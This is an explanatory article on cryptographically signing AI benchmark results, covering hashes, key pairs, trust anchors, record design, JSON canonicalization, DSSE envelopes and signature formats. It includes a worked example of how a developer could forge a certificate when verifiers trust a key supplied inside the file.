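# Signed evaluation certificates for AI models and the keys used to check them

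## What a signed evaluation certificate is and what checking one involves

A signed evaluation certificate is a digital record stating that a named AI model got a named result on a named test, with a digital signature attached. The signature is a number that the issuing organisation computes from the record and a secret it holds. A recipient who already has the right key can use the signature to check who signed the record and whether it has changed since. Such signatures have long protected software downloads and electronic payments, but their use for AI test results is new and still rare.

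### Scores as plain text

Most published scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Typically a developer runs the benchmark and puts the result in the model's documentation as ordinary text, which other people often copy. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports on open-weight models (models whose internal parameters anyone can download), found that 22 took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports. Someone who copies a score can mistype it or deliberately make it look better, and a reader can't detect the change from the copy alone.

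Rerunning the test would expose a false score, but most readers cannot do that. Some lack the computing power or access to the model, and many more lack details of how the test was run. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed for a rerun was missing. Readers can rarely compare scores from different organisations either, since 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of the cases, so a mismatch is weak evidence of tampering.

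Newer evaluation tools can have the same weakness. In *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)*, Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar (2026) propose a common interface for testing AI agents, which are models that use software tools as well as producing text. Their program runs an agent through a list of scenarios, grades its answers and tool calls, and writes the results to a web page and a JSON file, a structured text format that other programs can read. They state that the current release, described in August 2026, does not sign these reports and that anyone who handles them could edit them. A developer's build server may produce a report that an analytics service takes in and a compliance auditor reads months later. One of the program's commands reads a series of saved reports and can stop a software build when pass rates fall. An engineer could raise the latest pass rate in a text editor to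 get the build through, and the file would look no different from an unaltered one. Wattamwar and colleagues plan to add signatures but have not yet built them.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, examined the commercial evaluation services of Amazon, OpenAI and Google and found that none signs its results. Among the few exceptions elsewhere is Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, which has attached signed verification tokens to some scores. Another is a prototype platform, described in *AIBoMGen* (2026), that trains models and signs a record of the data, the finished model and its metrics.

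### Digests, key pairs and signatures

Suppose a fictional testing firm, Calder, has evaluated a model named Heron-2 on a set of medical questions and wants to certify the model's score of 81.2%.

Calder first computes a digest of its record. A digest is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of a file, produced by a procedure called a hash function. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any ordinary size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the digest of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the American standards agency's specification for signatures, requires two properties of a hash function. With any realistic amount of computing, nobody should be able to find a file that produces a given digest, or find two different files with the same digest.

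A digest alone doesn't stop anyone from altering the record, because whoever edits it can compute a new digest for the edited version. Calder therefore also generates two matched keys, called a key pair. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign. It gives out the public key, which anyone can use to check a signature but not to make one.

RSA, one of the three signature methods that the standard approves, can be shown with small numbers. Suppose Calder's public key is the pair (33, 3) and its private key is 7. To sign a digest, Calder raises it to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder. To check the signature, anyone can raise it to the 3rd power, divide by 33 and keep the remainder, which should be the original digest. This works because 33 is 3 × 11, and 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20.

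A toy digest of a score is the remainder after removing the decimal point and dividing by 33. The score 81.2 becomes 812, which gives a digest of 20.

- Signing: 20⁷ leaves remainder 26, so the signature is 26.
- Checking: 26³ leaves remainder 20, which matches the digest.

If someone changes the score to 91.2 without changing the signature, a recipient computes a digest of 21 from the altered record but still gets 20 from the signature. The two values differ, so the recipient rejects the certificate.

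The miniature has two faults that real systems avoid. Anyone can factor 33 and recover the private key, whereas a typical real RSA key contains a number of more than 600 digits. The toy digest is also far too short. A score of 84.5 becomes 845, which also leaves remainder 20, so a cheat could raise the score from 81.2 to 84.5 and Calder's signature would still pass. With a good hash function, it is infeasible to find such a pair of records. Real RSA also pads the digest in a prescribed way before signing. NIST does not expect any of its three approved methods to withstand a large quantum computer, which matters for certificates that people mean to rely on for many years.

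### The parties and what each might do

The names for the parties come from work on digital credentials such as driving licences and diplomas. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025), a World Wide Web Consortium standard, describes five roles. The issuer makes the claims, and the subject is whatever the claims are about. The holder has the credential and presents it to a verifier, who decides whether to rely on it. A registry, which may be just a trusted database, helps them all create and check identifiers, public keys and lists of withdrawn credentials. For an evaluation certificate, the subject is the model, and the holder is normally the developer, a reseller, or a company with a product built on the model. The standard gives a similar example in which a pet owner holds the pet's credentials.

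Suppose the verifier is a hospital that is thinking of buying Heron-2, and the holder is the model's developer. The developer has the clearest motive to cheat because it wants the sale, and it has the opportunity because it handles the certificate. It could edit the score or forge a whole certificate in Calder's name, and a signature is a good defence against both. It could also present a genuine certificate for another version of the model. To detect that, the hospital needs something more in the record, such as a digest of the model's files. If Calder tested Heron-2 four times, the developer could show only the best certificate, and the hospital could not tell from its signature that the other three exist.

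Calder, the issuer, depends on its reputation, so it wants verifiers to accept its certificates and wants no false ones in circulation. But the developer may well be paying for the test, and Calder could run it carelessly or certify a test that it never ran. Calder could also try to disown a certificate that had become embarrassing. A signature makes that difficult because only Calder should have been able to produce it, a property called non-repudiation. The hospital mostly wants a figure it can rely on, but after a bad purchase it might alter its copy of the certificate to blame Calder for a score that Calder never gave. In that case the signature protects Calder.

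Often there is no separate issuer like Calder, and the developer runs the test, signs the record and presents it. The signature then protects the score against tampering by anyone except the developer, which has the most to gain from inflating it. *The novelty exposed* found third-party evaluations in only eight of its 40 reports. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a catalogue of ways to check compliance with AI treaties, rates self-reported results as providing very little confidence on their own. A developer's signature adds only a little confidence. It shows that the developer vouched for the score, which may matter if the score later turns out to be false.

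### Public-key certificates and trust anchors

In cryptography, "certificate" usually means a public-key certificate, which is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given party. The usual format is X.509, an International Telecommunication Union standard from 1988 that web browsers rely on whenever they open a secure page. The organisation that signs a public-key certificate is called a certification authority. The issuer of an evaluation certificate vouches for how a model did on a test rather than for who owns a key.

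The hospital may need both. If it does not have Calder's public key, it can accept a public-key certificate in which an authority it trusts names Calder as the key's owner. It can then use that key to check the record on Heron-2. The authority does not need to know anything about medical benchmarks or whether Calder runs them well.

But the hospital now needs the authority's public key. A series of certificates of any length has to end in a key that the hospital accepted beforehand and did not derive from anything the developer has just handed over. Such a key is called a trust anchor. *Trust Anchor Management Requirements* (Reddy and Wallace, 2010) defines it as a public key with associated data that limit what the key may be used to verify. A verifier's set of trust anchors is its trust store. Calder's own key can be an anchor, in which case the hospital doesn't need the authority.

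The limits matter because several programs may share the same store of keys. Reddy and Wallace give the example of a timestamping service's key, which somebody installs so that programs can check when a document was signed. Another program that shares the store may accept the key for a purpose nobody intended. A hospital that relies on Calder for medical benchmarks should restrict Calder's key to those benchmarks, and certainly should not let it approve software updates.

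Each verifier also has its own trust anchors. The hospital may have Calder's key in its store while a bank does not, so the same certificate will pass at the hospital and fail at the bank without either having made a mistake. In the *AIBoMGen* prototype, the platform signs everything with one key pair and shares the public key with verifiers. In the procedure the paper describes, the verifier uploads the signed record and the platform checks it. A verifier with the key in its own trust store can check the signature itself instead of relying on the platform's result.

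### Three questions for the verifier

When the certificate for Heron-2 arrives, the hospital wants to know whether anyone has altered the certificate since it was signed, who signed it, and whether its claim is true.

To check a signature, a program takes a record, a signature and a public key, and returns yes or no. A yes means that someone with the matching private key signed exactly these bytes. If the hospital supplied Calder's public key from its trust store, a yes means that the record is unchanged since Calder signed it, assuming nobody has stolen Calder's private key. If the hospital supplied a different key, a yes means only that the owner of that key signed the record, perhaps after changing the score. A key that arrives inside the certificate therefore cannot identify the issuer. A no is harder to interpret, because an altered score, a damaged file and the wrong public key all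 produce it.

NIST notes that anyone with a consistent key pair can sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. Its standard therefore calls the signer a "claimed signatory" until the verifier has adequate assurance of the signer's identity. The standard uses "verification" for the arithmetic alone, and "validation" for the arithmetic plus assurance that the claimed signatory owns the key pair and possesses the private key, and that the public key is mathematically sound. In the credentials standard, Sporny and colleagues use "validation" for a different step, in which the verifier decides by its own rules whether a claim is good enough to act on.

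Whichever key the hospital uses, verifying a credential does not imply that its claims are true, as Sporny and colleagues state. A claim can be wrong even if nobody lied. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which presents a common format for evaluation results, reports rerunning three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a public evaluation suite, and comparing the scores answer by answer. On one reasoning benchmark, the official answers from Pythia, an openly available model, were blank and scored zero. The rerun produced real text and low scores above zero. The difference came from the software setup that delivered the model's answers in the official run. If HELM had signed those zeros, the signature would have passed every check against HELM's key, even though the zeros misrepresented the model.

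The same limit applies to the signatures that Wattamwar and colleagues plan for their agent reports. Signed digests of the test definition and agent version would show which test and agent the signer named, but not that the signer had run that agent on that test. An outside evaluator would have to judge this from other evidence, such as logs of the run or a repeat of the test by someone else. Wattamwar and colleagues expect an evaluator to be able to confirm that a result "genuinely corresponds" to the test definition and agent version it claims, which is somewhat too strong.

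## Building the record and signing it

A signature protects only the signed bytes. If Calder signs just "Heron-2, 81.2%", the developer can show the hospital a valid signature and still mislead it about which version of Heron-2 Calder tested, on which questions and when. So the record needs to include every fact that somebody might gain by changing or leaving vague.

Suppose Calder gave Heron-2 1,000 medical questions and marked 812 of the answers right. Its record could look like this in JSON, with the digests cut short:

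```
{
  "type": "calder-evaluation/v1",
  "issuer": "Calder",
  "key_id": "calder-2026-a",
  "model": "Heron-2",
  "model_sha256": "9f3ac2...",
  "test": "Calder Clinical Questions",
  "test_revision": "3.1",
  "test_sha256": "04be77...",
  "software": "calder-run 2.4.0",
  "prompts_sha256": "51b0e7...",
  "temperature": 0,
  "answers_per_item": 1,
  "items": 1000,
  "correct": 812,
  "score_percent": 81.2,
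  "standard_error": 1.2,
  "attempt": 1,
  "run_date": "2026-11-16",
  "logs_sha256": "c86d14...",
  "expires": "2027-11-16"
}
```

The field names are Calder's own. In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, Keita and Homan (2026) propose a similar signed record for the figures in research papers. Their record contains digests of the code, the configuration and the program's output, the reported figures, and a description of the hardware. Calder adds a digest of the model and an expiry date because a buyer has to match the certificate to a product.

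### Which model

A developer could have Heron-2 tested and then sell a smaller, cheaper model under the same name. If the record contains a digest of the tested model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the hospital can compute the digest of the weight files it received and see that the digests differ.

The digest should cover more than the weights. A model usually comes as a set of files, including a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model reads. A faulty tokenizer can ruin the answers even if the weights haven't changed. Calder therefore lists every file with its digest, and `model_sha256` is the digest of that list.

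Some mismatches don't involve tampering. Developers often quantize a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. Quantizing changes the model's answers a little and its digest completely, so Calder would have to test the quantized copy separately. Sharif (2026) proposes in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* that whoever quantizes a model sign a record linking the digests of the two versions and giving the rounding error in each layer. The hospital could learn from such a record where its copy came from, but not how the copy would score. The proposal was an individual draft that expired in October 2026.

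Saving the same weights in another file format also changes the files' digest. Sharif avoids this by hashing the weight arrays in a fixed order, whatever files they came in. That digest leaves out the tokenizer and configuration, so a record that used it would need separate digests for those.

Many models never leave the developer's servers, and Calder can only send them questions through an API, an interface for other programs, so it has no files to hash. It can record the version name the developer gave, such as "heron-2-2026-10-01", and the dates of its first and last questions. This is much weaker evidence than a hash, because the developer controls the name and can attach it to different weights the following week. The hospital has no hash to compute and compare, and Calder can't tell whether the developer served a stronger model during the test. Calder can certify only that whatever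 the developer served under that name on those dates got 812 questions right.

Sharif lists the silent replacement of a model with a cheaper one among the incidents behind the draft, but names no provider or date. The suggested remedy is for the provider to sign every answer together with a digest of the weights that produced it. Calder could then record that digest, and the hospital could check for it in later answers. But the provider still supplies the digest, so a dishonest one could attach the old digest to answers from a new model.

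### Which test

Test owners correct wrong answers and replace bad questions, so one test name can cover several sets of questions. Without a revision number, the developer could compare Heron-2's score on an easy early revision with a competitor's score on a harder one. The revision number is only a label, so the record also includes `test_sha256`, a hash that identifies the exact file of questions and answers.

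The version of the test software matters because the software decides, for instance, whether "B) aspirin" counts as "B". The blank Pythia answers that HELM scored as zero were caused by how the software was set up. If Calder later finds a similar fault in version 2.4.0 of its own program, anyone holding its certificates can tell which ones are affected.

The prompts are the instructions and worked examples that Calder puts before each question. Calder may want to keep them private, so it signs a digest of them and can show the text to an auditor later. The temperature setting controls how random the model's choice of words is, with 0 the least random. The number of answers allowed per question can matter even more. A model that gets a question right half the time will get it right at least once in five independent tries about 97% of the time. If the record didn't include the number of tries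 Heron-2 had, the developer could present a five-try score beside a competitor's one-try score.

### The score and the evidence for it

Recording the number of questions helps readers detect when some have been dropped. Suppose Heron-2 took too long on 60 questions and the test program dropped them instead of marking them wrong. The score would become 812 out of 940, or 86.4%. A reader who knows that the test has 1,000 questions would see from the recorded total that 60 are missing.

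The standard error estimates how far the score might have moved if Calder had drawn a different 1,000 questions of the same kind. For a share *p* of right answers on *n* questions, it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.812 × 0.188/1000) ≈ 0.0124,

or about 1.2 percentage points. A range of roughly two standard errors either side, from 78.8% to 83.6%, is the usual 95% interval. A competitor's 80% on a similar test would therefore be no clear sign that Heron-2 is better. With only 100 questions the standard error would be about 3.9 points.

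The formula assumes that the questions are independent. If the test asks five questions about each of 200 patients, a model that misunderstands one patient may get all five wrong. In the worst case, the test is only as precise as a 200-question test, and the standard error is 2.8 points. The hospital could compute the formula's standard error itself from the two counts, so signing that figure prevents little fraud, but it does make it harder for the developer to quote the score as if it were exact.

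The `attempt` field is meant to expose a developer that has a model tested four times and shows only the best certificate. Keita and Homan have the signing service record every run when it ends, including failed and interrupted ones. The final record then includes the number of runs and how many the author kept. Calder's field is a simpler version. If the hospital saw a 4 there, it would know to ask about the other three attempts. Neither approach covers runs outside the system, so the developer could practise on a leaked copy of the questions and come to Calder only when it was confident.

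The logs contain each question, the model's answer and the mark. Calder keeps them private so that the questions don't leak, but the signed digest commits Calder to one version. If somebody disputes the score a year later, an auditor can obtain the logs, recompute the digest to check that they haven't been altered, and count the right answers. Calder needs to keep the logs at least until the certificate expires, because the digest is no use without them.

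With a plain digest, Calder has to show an auditor the whole log to prove anything about one answer. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, avoids this. Calder computes a digest for each of the 1,000 entries, joins the digests in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one digest remains, which takes ten rounds. It signs that last digest. To prove what Heron-2 answered to question 417, Calder shows that entry and at most ten other digests, and the auditor uses them to recompute the last digest and check that it matches the signed one. Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, use such a tree for measurements of computer hardware, so that a reader can audit any single figure. They also bind each published figure by digest to the raw observations and to the calculation that produced it, and an auditor can repeat the calculation offline. Calder's calculation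 would be the number of right answers divided by 1,000.

### The issuer, the key and the dates

The record includes the issuer's name, and the hospital's trust store lists each issuer's name beside its key. The hospital can therefore reject a certificate that names Calder but was signed by another testing firm. Without this check, any firm the hospital trusted could issue certificates in Calder's name.

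The key identifier is a short label that the verifier uses to choose which of the issuer's keys to try. Calder made up the label "calder-2026-a". An issuer can also derive the label from the key, and the library documented in pkg.go.dev's *Package dsse* (2025) has a function that does this with SHA-256. Either way, the label is no evidence of who signed, since anyone can copy it.

The run date stops a holder from presenting an old result as new. Age matters because test questions often end up on the internet and in training data, after which a high score means less. Calder writes the run date itself, so a reader who doubts it needs a timestamp from somebody else. The expiry date limits how long Calder stands behind the result, and the holder can't extend it without invalidating the signature. A year may be reasonable for a fixed set of weights, but a few weeks would be safer for a model behind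 an API, which the developer can change at any time.

### Agreeing on the exact bytes

JSON lets people write the same facts in many ways. These two lines hold the same information:

```
{"correct":812,"items":1000}
{ "items": 1e3, "correct": 812 }
```

The two lines have different bytes, so their SHA-256 digests differ, and a signature on one line fails on the other. This can easily happen by accident. The hospital's document system might read Calder's certificate into a database and later write it out with the fields in another order. The signature would then fail even though no facts had changed.

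Canonicalization solves this by giving each record a single spelling. Before signing, Calder rewrites the record by fixed rules, and before checking, the hospital rewrites its copy by the same rules. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, published in 2020 as RFC 8785, give these rules for JSON:

- Remove all spaces and line breaks between elements.
- Write numbers as JavaScript does, so that 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 2e-3 becomes 0.002.
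- Write text with one fixed set of escape codes for special characters.
- Sort the field names, including those in nested objects, but leave lists in their original order.
- Encode the result in UTF-8, the usual way of storing text as bytes.

Under these rules both lines above become the first one.

A record could contain `correct` twice, once as 812 and once as 912. Some programs keep the first value and others the last, so the hospital's checking program and its display program might use different scores. RFC 8785 forbids duplicate names for this reason, and the checking program has to reject records that contain them.

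Large whole numbers are another problem. The scheme stores numbers in a 64-bit format that is exact for whole numbers only up to about nine quadrillion. Test programs often use a long random number, called a seed, to make a run repeatable. The seeds 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 are both stored as 9007199254740992, so someone could swap one for the other without invalidating the signature. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such numbers as text. The scheme also leaves text unchanged, so an "é" stored as one character and an "é" stored as an "e" plus an accent give different digests, even though they look the same on screen.

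Both parties also have to use the same canonical form. Like RFC 8785, Alpay and Başaran sort field names and remove spaces, but they also end each record with a line break. The same record would therefore have different digests under the two schemes.

### Signing the stored bytes in an envelope

The alternative is for Calder to save the record once, sign those bytes and send them unchanged. The hospital checks the signature on the bytes it received before reading the record.

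The Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE) does this with a small JSON wrapper. Sigstore's *package dsse*, part of an open-source signing project, describes its contents. The payload is the record, written in base64, a code that turns any bytes into plain letters, digits and a few symbols. This makes the record about a third longer, but programs that reformat JSON leave the payload alone. The payload type states how to read the record. The envelope also holds one or more signatures, so the developer could sign the same record as Calder. Each signature may have a key identifier beside it. Calder's finished envelope would look like this:

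```
{
  "payloadType": "application/vnd.calder.eval+json",
  "payload": "eyJ0eXBl...",
  "signatures": [
    {"keyid": "calder-2026-a", "sig": "q83vEj..."}
  ]
}
```

The signature covers both the type and the payload. DSSE joins them into one string, the pre-authentication encoding:

PAE(type, payload) = "DSSEv1" + space + length of type + space + type + space + length of payload + space + payload

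The lengths are in bytes. For a tiny record that holds only the two counts, Calder would sign:

```
DSSEv1 32 application/vnd.calder.eval+json 28 {"correct":812,"items":1000}
```

The lengths keep anyone from moving the boundary between the type and the payload. Without them, the type "a b" with the payload "c" and the type "a" with the payload "b c" would both give the string "a b c", so a signature on one pair would be valid for the other. With the lengths, the first pair gives "3 a b 1 c" and the second gives "1 a 3 b c".

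For evaluation certificates, the envelope seems the better choice. It avoids all the problems of rewriting, and nobody needs to edit a certificate after signing. DSSE's designers rejected an older signature scheme partly because it relied on canonicalization. Canonical JSON does keep a signed record readable, which Rundgren and colleagues say simplifies documentation and logging. But the hospital must then parse a stranger's data before checking the signature, which gives an attacker a chance to exploit faults in the parser. With DSSE, the hospital has to parse only the simple wrapper before that check.

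### Why the record type belongs in the signed bytes

Suppose Calder also sends its clients draft results before a second person has checked the marking. It signs these with the same key and uses the same fields. If the label "draft" sat outside the signed bytes, the developer could change it to "final" and the signature would still pass. DSSE prevents this by signing the payload type. If Calder used canonical JSON without an envelope, it would need to put the type inside the record, as in the first field of the example.

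The type should change when the meaning of the record changes. pkg.go.dev's *predicate* (2026) documents a program that signs evidence about software, including whether people reviewed a change to the code. A new version of its review record added a field showing whether the evidence was complete. Older verifiers did not recognise the field and could have accepted incomplete evidence as proof, so the developers gave the new version a new type, which older verifiers do not recognise. Calder would face the same problem if it added a field called `provisional`. An old program at the hospital would ignore the field and treat a provisional score as final, unless the type changed from v1 to v2 and the program rejected types it did not recognise.

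### Signing with Ed25519

Calder can sign the encoded bytes with Ed25519, a widely used signature method specified in *EdDSA* (Josefsson and Liusvaara, 2017). It belongs to one of the three families of methods in NIST's *Digital Signature Standard*. The private and public keys are 32 bytes each. A signature is 64 bytes, or 88 characters in base64, while a typical RSA signature is 256 bytes. The signature is the same size however long the record is, and the first test example in *EdDSA* is a 64-byte signature on an empty message.

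Ed25519 uses arithmetic on points of a curve, but small whole numbers show the idea. When powers of 2 are divided by 23, the remainders repeat every 11 powers.

- Calder's private key is 7. Its public key is 2⁷, which leaves remainder 13.
- To sign, Calder takes a one-time secret number, say 5, and computes 2⁵, which leaves remainder 9.
- It hashes the 9, its public key and the record together. Suppose the result is 3.
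- It computes 5 + 3 × 7 = 26, which leaves remainder 4 when divided by 11. The signature is the pair (9, 4).
- The hospital repeats the hash and gets 3. It then checks that 2⁴ and 9 × 13³ leave the same remainder when divided by 23. Both leave 16.

The check works because 2 raised to the power 5 + 3 × 7 equals 2⁵ multiplied by three copies of 2⁷. If someone alters the record and the hash becomes 4, the hospital computes 9 × 13⁴, which leaves remainder 1, and rejects the certificate. With numbers this small, anyone could find the private key by trying all the powers, but Ed25519 has far too many possibilities to try.

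Calder must never use the same one-time number for two different records. If it reused the one-time number 5 to sign a second record whose hash was 4, the two sums would be 5 + 3 × 7 and 5 + 4 × 7. Their difference is 7, the private key. Ed25519 avoids this by computing the one-time number from the record and a secret derived from the private key. Different records therefore get different numbers, and the signer doesn't need a good source of random numbers for each signature.

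### Existing formats

Calder doesn't have to invent its own format. The closest existing software format is in-toto, a framework for signed statements about how a program was built or tested. Its *Statement layer specification* defines a record in three parts. The subject lists the files the statement covers and their digests, the predicate type names the kind of claim, and the predicate contains the claim itself. Issuers usually sign the statement in a DSSE envelope, which puts the key identifier beside the signature, outside the signed bytes.

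A verifier matches the subject by its digest and can ignore its name, which suits Calder's purpose. A statement may list several digests of the same file, made with different hash functions, and a match on any one is enough. This is risky if one of the functions is weak. Researchers have long been able to make two files with the same digest under MD5, an old hash function. If Calder listed an MD5 digest beside the SHA-256 one, a developer could prepare two models with the same MD5 digest, submit the good one and sell the other. The specification leaves the issuer and verifier to agree on acceptable functions, and the hospital should accept only strong ones. Every subject also needs a digest, so a model behind an API doesn't fit the format well.

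in-toto has a ready-made predicate for test results, but it suits software tests better than benchmarks. in-toto's schema has an overall result, a description of the configuration, a link to the run, and lists of the tests that passed, failed or gave warnings. The program documented in *predicate* allows only PASSED, WARNED or FAILED as the overall result. There is no field for 81.2%, a standard error or an expiry date. Calder could list 812 question numbers as passed and 188 as failed, and the hospital could count them. It would also have to choose a pass mark, and a reader who looked only at the word PASSED could not tell 81% from 99%. Defining a new predicate type for benchmark scores would be cleaner, and in-toto accepts proposals for these.

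JSON Web Signature (JWS), which many websites use for login tokens, also signs stored bytes. It encodes a header and the payload in a variant of base64, joins them with a full stop and signs the result. The header names the signature method and usually holds the key identifier, so the signature normally covers the identifier too. The standard allows the method "none", for tokens with no signature, and some early libraries accepted forged tokens that used it. DSSE's designers rejected JWS because it had too many insecure implementations and features. COSE follows a similar design in a compact binary format for small devices. Its key identifier can go in the signed or unsigned part of the header.

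The Verifiable Credentials standard from Sporny and colleagues has fields for the issuer, the subject and the dates of validity, and Calder would add its own fields for the test and score. An issuer can wrap the credential in JWS or COSE, with the key identifier in the JWS or COSE header. It can also put a proof inside the credential, with a link that identifies the key. Embedding a proof this way requires canonicalization, and one version combines RFC 8785 with Ed25519. W3C, which publishes the standard, has withdrawn an earlier method, *vc jws 2020*, and recommends wrapping for issuers that want to use JWS.

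| Format | What the issuer signs | Where the key identifier sits |
|---|---|---|
| in-toto in a DSSE envelope | File digests and a claim about the files | Beside the signature, unsigned |
| JSON Web Signature | Any payload, with a header | In the header, usually signed |
| COSE | Any payload, with a binary header | In the signed or unsigned header |
| W3C Verifiable Credentials | Claims about a subject | In the JWS or COSE header, or in the proof |
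| OpenSSF Model Signing | A list of model files and their digests | In the separate signature file |

The last format in the table is the easiest to confuse with an evaluation certificate. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for developers to sign the models they publish. The signing program hashes every file, lists the digests and signs the list. It puts the signature in a separate file, so the model itself does not change. The project's own software, *model-signing 1.1.1*, implements this with an in-toto statement inside a DSSE envelope, both already described. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* (2025) reports that the company has used the format since March 2025 to sign all the models it publishes in its own catalogue.

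A model signature shows that the files are the ones the publisher released, which helps detect tampering on a download site. It contains no evaluation score, and a publisher can sign a bad model. Maruseac and colleagues mention plans to add details such as training data sources and hardware, but they don't list evaluation results.

The two kinds of signature work well together. Calder can take the list of files from Heron-2's model signature, check the list against the copy it tested, and use the list's digest as `model_sha256`. The hospital can then check the developer's signature on its download and look for the same digest in Calder's certificate. Both kinds of signature can use in-toto and DSSE, so much of the same software can handle them.

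A model's signature file can also contain material for checking the signature, such as a public-key certificate. In the commands that Maruseac and colleagues give, the verifier must still supply either the signer's expected identity or a root certificate it already trusts.

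## Why a key supplied with the certificate cannot show who issued it

To check Calder's signature, the hospital needs Calder's public key. The easiest place to find one is the certificate file, and several signature formats have a field for it. But the hospital gets the file from the developer, who can replace the key as easily as the score.

### The forgery

Suppose Calder adds a `public_key` field to its envelope, and the hospital's program checks each signature with whatever key it finds in that field. The developer of Heron-2 holds the genuine certificate, for 812 right answers out of 1,000, and wants one for 912. It takes these steps:

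1. Decode the payload and change `correct` from 812 to 912 and `score_percent` from 81.2 to 91.2. Lower `standard_error` from 1.2 to 0.9 as well, in case anyone recomputes it.
2. Leave the other fields alone. The issuer is still "Calder", the key identifier is still "calder-2026-a", and the model digest still matches Heron-2's files.
3. Generate a new Ed25519 key pair.
4. Sign the altered payload and its type with the new private key.
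5. Put the new payload, signature and public key into the envelope in place of Calder's.

The result looks just like a genuine certificate:

```
{
  "payloadType": "application/vnd.calder.eval+json",
  "payload": "eyJ0eXBl...",
  "signatures": [
    {"keyid": "calder-2026-a",
     "public_key": "Zk81Tq...",
     "sig": "h7WmPc..."}
  ]
}
```

The hospital's program checks the signature with the supplied key and gets a yes. It reports "valid" and displays the issuer's name, "Calder".

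The small numbers from the Ed25519 example show why the check passes. Calder's private key was 7 and its public key was 13. The developer picks 4 as a private key, so its public key is 2⁴, or 16.

- The developer takes 6 as its one-time number. 2⁶ leaves remainder 18 when divided by 23.
- It hashes the 18, its own public key and the altered record. Suppose the result is 5.
- It computes 6 + 5 × 4 = 26, which leaves remainder 4 when divided by 11. The signature is (18, 4).
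- The hospital reads the key 16 from the file, repeats the hash and gets 5. It finds that 2⁴ and 18 × 16⁵ both leave 16, and accepts.

If the hospital had used Calder's real key, 13, the hash would have been different, because the public key is one of its inputs. Suppose the hash were 2. Then 18 × 13² leaves 6, not 16, so the hospital rejects the certificate.

The developer has generated one key pair and made one signature, which takes a laptop less than a millisecond. It did not need Calder's private key or a weakness in Ed25519 or SHA-256.

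The forged record is now inconsistent with its `logs_sha256` field, which holds the digest of logs with 812 right answers. An auditor who had those logs would catch the lie. But Calder keeps them private, so the hospital would have to contact Calder to see them, and if it can reach Calder reliably, it can ask for the key instead.

If Calder moved the public key into the signed payload, the developer could still forge a certificate by writing a new payload with its own key in it and signing that. The change would only stop someone from replacing the key while keeping Calder's old signature. Putting the key in a separate file in the same download, or on a web page that the certificate links to, doesn't help either, because the developer controls those too.

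### The condition behind the security proofs

Ed25519 is supposed to make forgery infeasible, so it may seem odd that forging a certificate is so easy. The explanation is in what cryptographers mean by forgery. The standard definition is existential unforgeability under chosen-message attack, or EUF-CMA, and it describes a game between an attacker and a referee:

1. The referee generates a key pair, keeps the private key and gives the attacker the public key.
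2. The attacker sends the referee any messages it likes, one after another, and gets back a valid signature on each.
3. The attacker hands in a message and a signature. It wins if the signature passes under the referee's public key and the referee never signed that message.

A signature method is secure in this sense if every attacker with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of winning. "Existential" means that the attacker wins by forging a signature on any new message, even a meaningless one. "Chosen-message" refers to the second step, which gives the attacker more help than it would get in practice. The developer could commission a few tests from Calder and study the certificates, but it could not get Calder to sign whatever text it chose.

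The attacker has no say over the key, however. In symbols, write pk for the public key that the referee generates, *m*₁ to *m*ₙ for the messages it signs, and *m*\* and σ\* for what the attacker hands in. The definition requires that

Pr[Verify(pk, *m*\*, σ\*) = yes, and *m*\* is none of *m*₁, …, *m*ₙ] is negligible.

The referee fixes pk before the attacker does anything. If a hospital takes the key from the certificate, the game is different because the attacker submits a public key pk\* along with the message and signature, and wins if Verify(pk\*, *m*\*, σ\*) = yes.

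That game is easy to win. The attacker generates a key pair (sk\*, pk\*), where sk\* is the private key, and signs *m*\* with sk\*. Any usable signature method has to satisfy a condition called correctness, which is that honest signatures pass:

Verify(pk, *m*, Sign(sk, *m*)) = yes, for every matched pair (sk, pk) and every message *m*.

So the attacker wins with probability 1. This does not contradict the security of Ed25519, because EUF-CMA covers only keys that the attacker did not choose. Longer keys or a method designed to withstand quantum computers wouldn't help, because every signature method must accept a signature made with the private key that matches the public key.

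A more sophisticated check on the same file would fail too. Suppose the hospital knows nothing about Calder except its name. Calder made its certificate by a public procedure: draw random numbers, generate a key pair, fill in the record and sign it. A program that accepts Calder's first certificate has to accept it whichever random numbers Calder drew. The developer can run the same procedure with its own random numbers and a score of 912. The result is statistically identical to what Calder would have issued if Heron-2 had really scored 912, so the program accepts the forgery exactly as often as it would accept the real certificate.

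Calder cannot fix this by including a second key that signs the first, or a public-key certificate from an authority whose own key is also in the file, because the developer can generate those keys too and write any names beside them. To tell the two certificates apart, the hospital needs some fact about Calder's actual key that it did not get from the developer.

### How a list of accepted keys changes the result

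Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces*, work through the same problem for online shops that sell software skills for robots. A publisher's package comes with a small file that contains the signature and the publisher's public key. A warehouse or hospital that runs the robots also keeps a folder of public keys it accepts. In the strict setting, its program installs a package only if

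Verify(pk, SHA256(*m*), σ) = yes, and pk is in *T*,

where *m* is the package, σ is the signature, pk is the supplied key and *T* is the set of keys in the folder.

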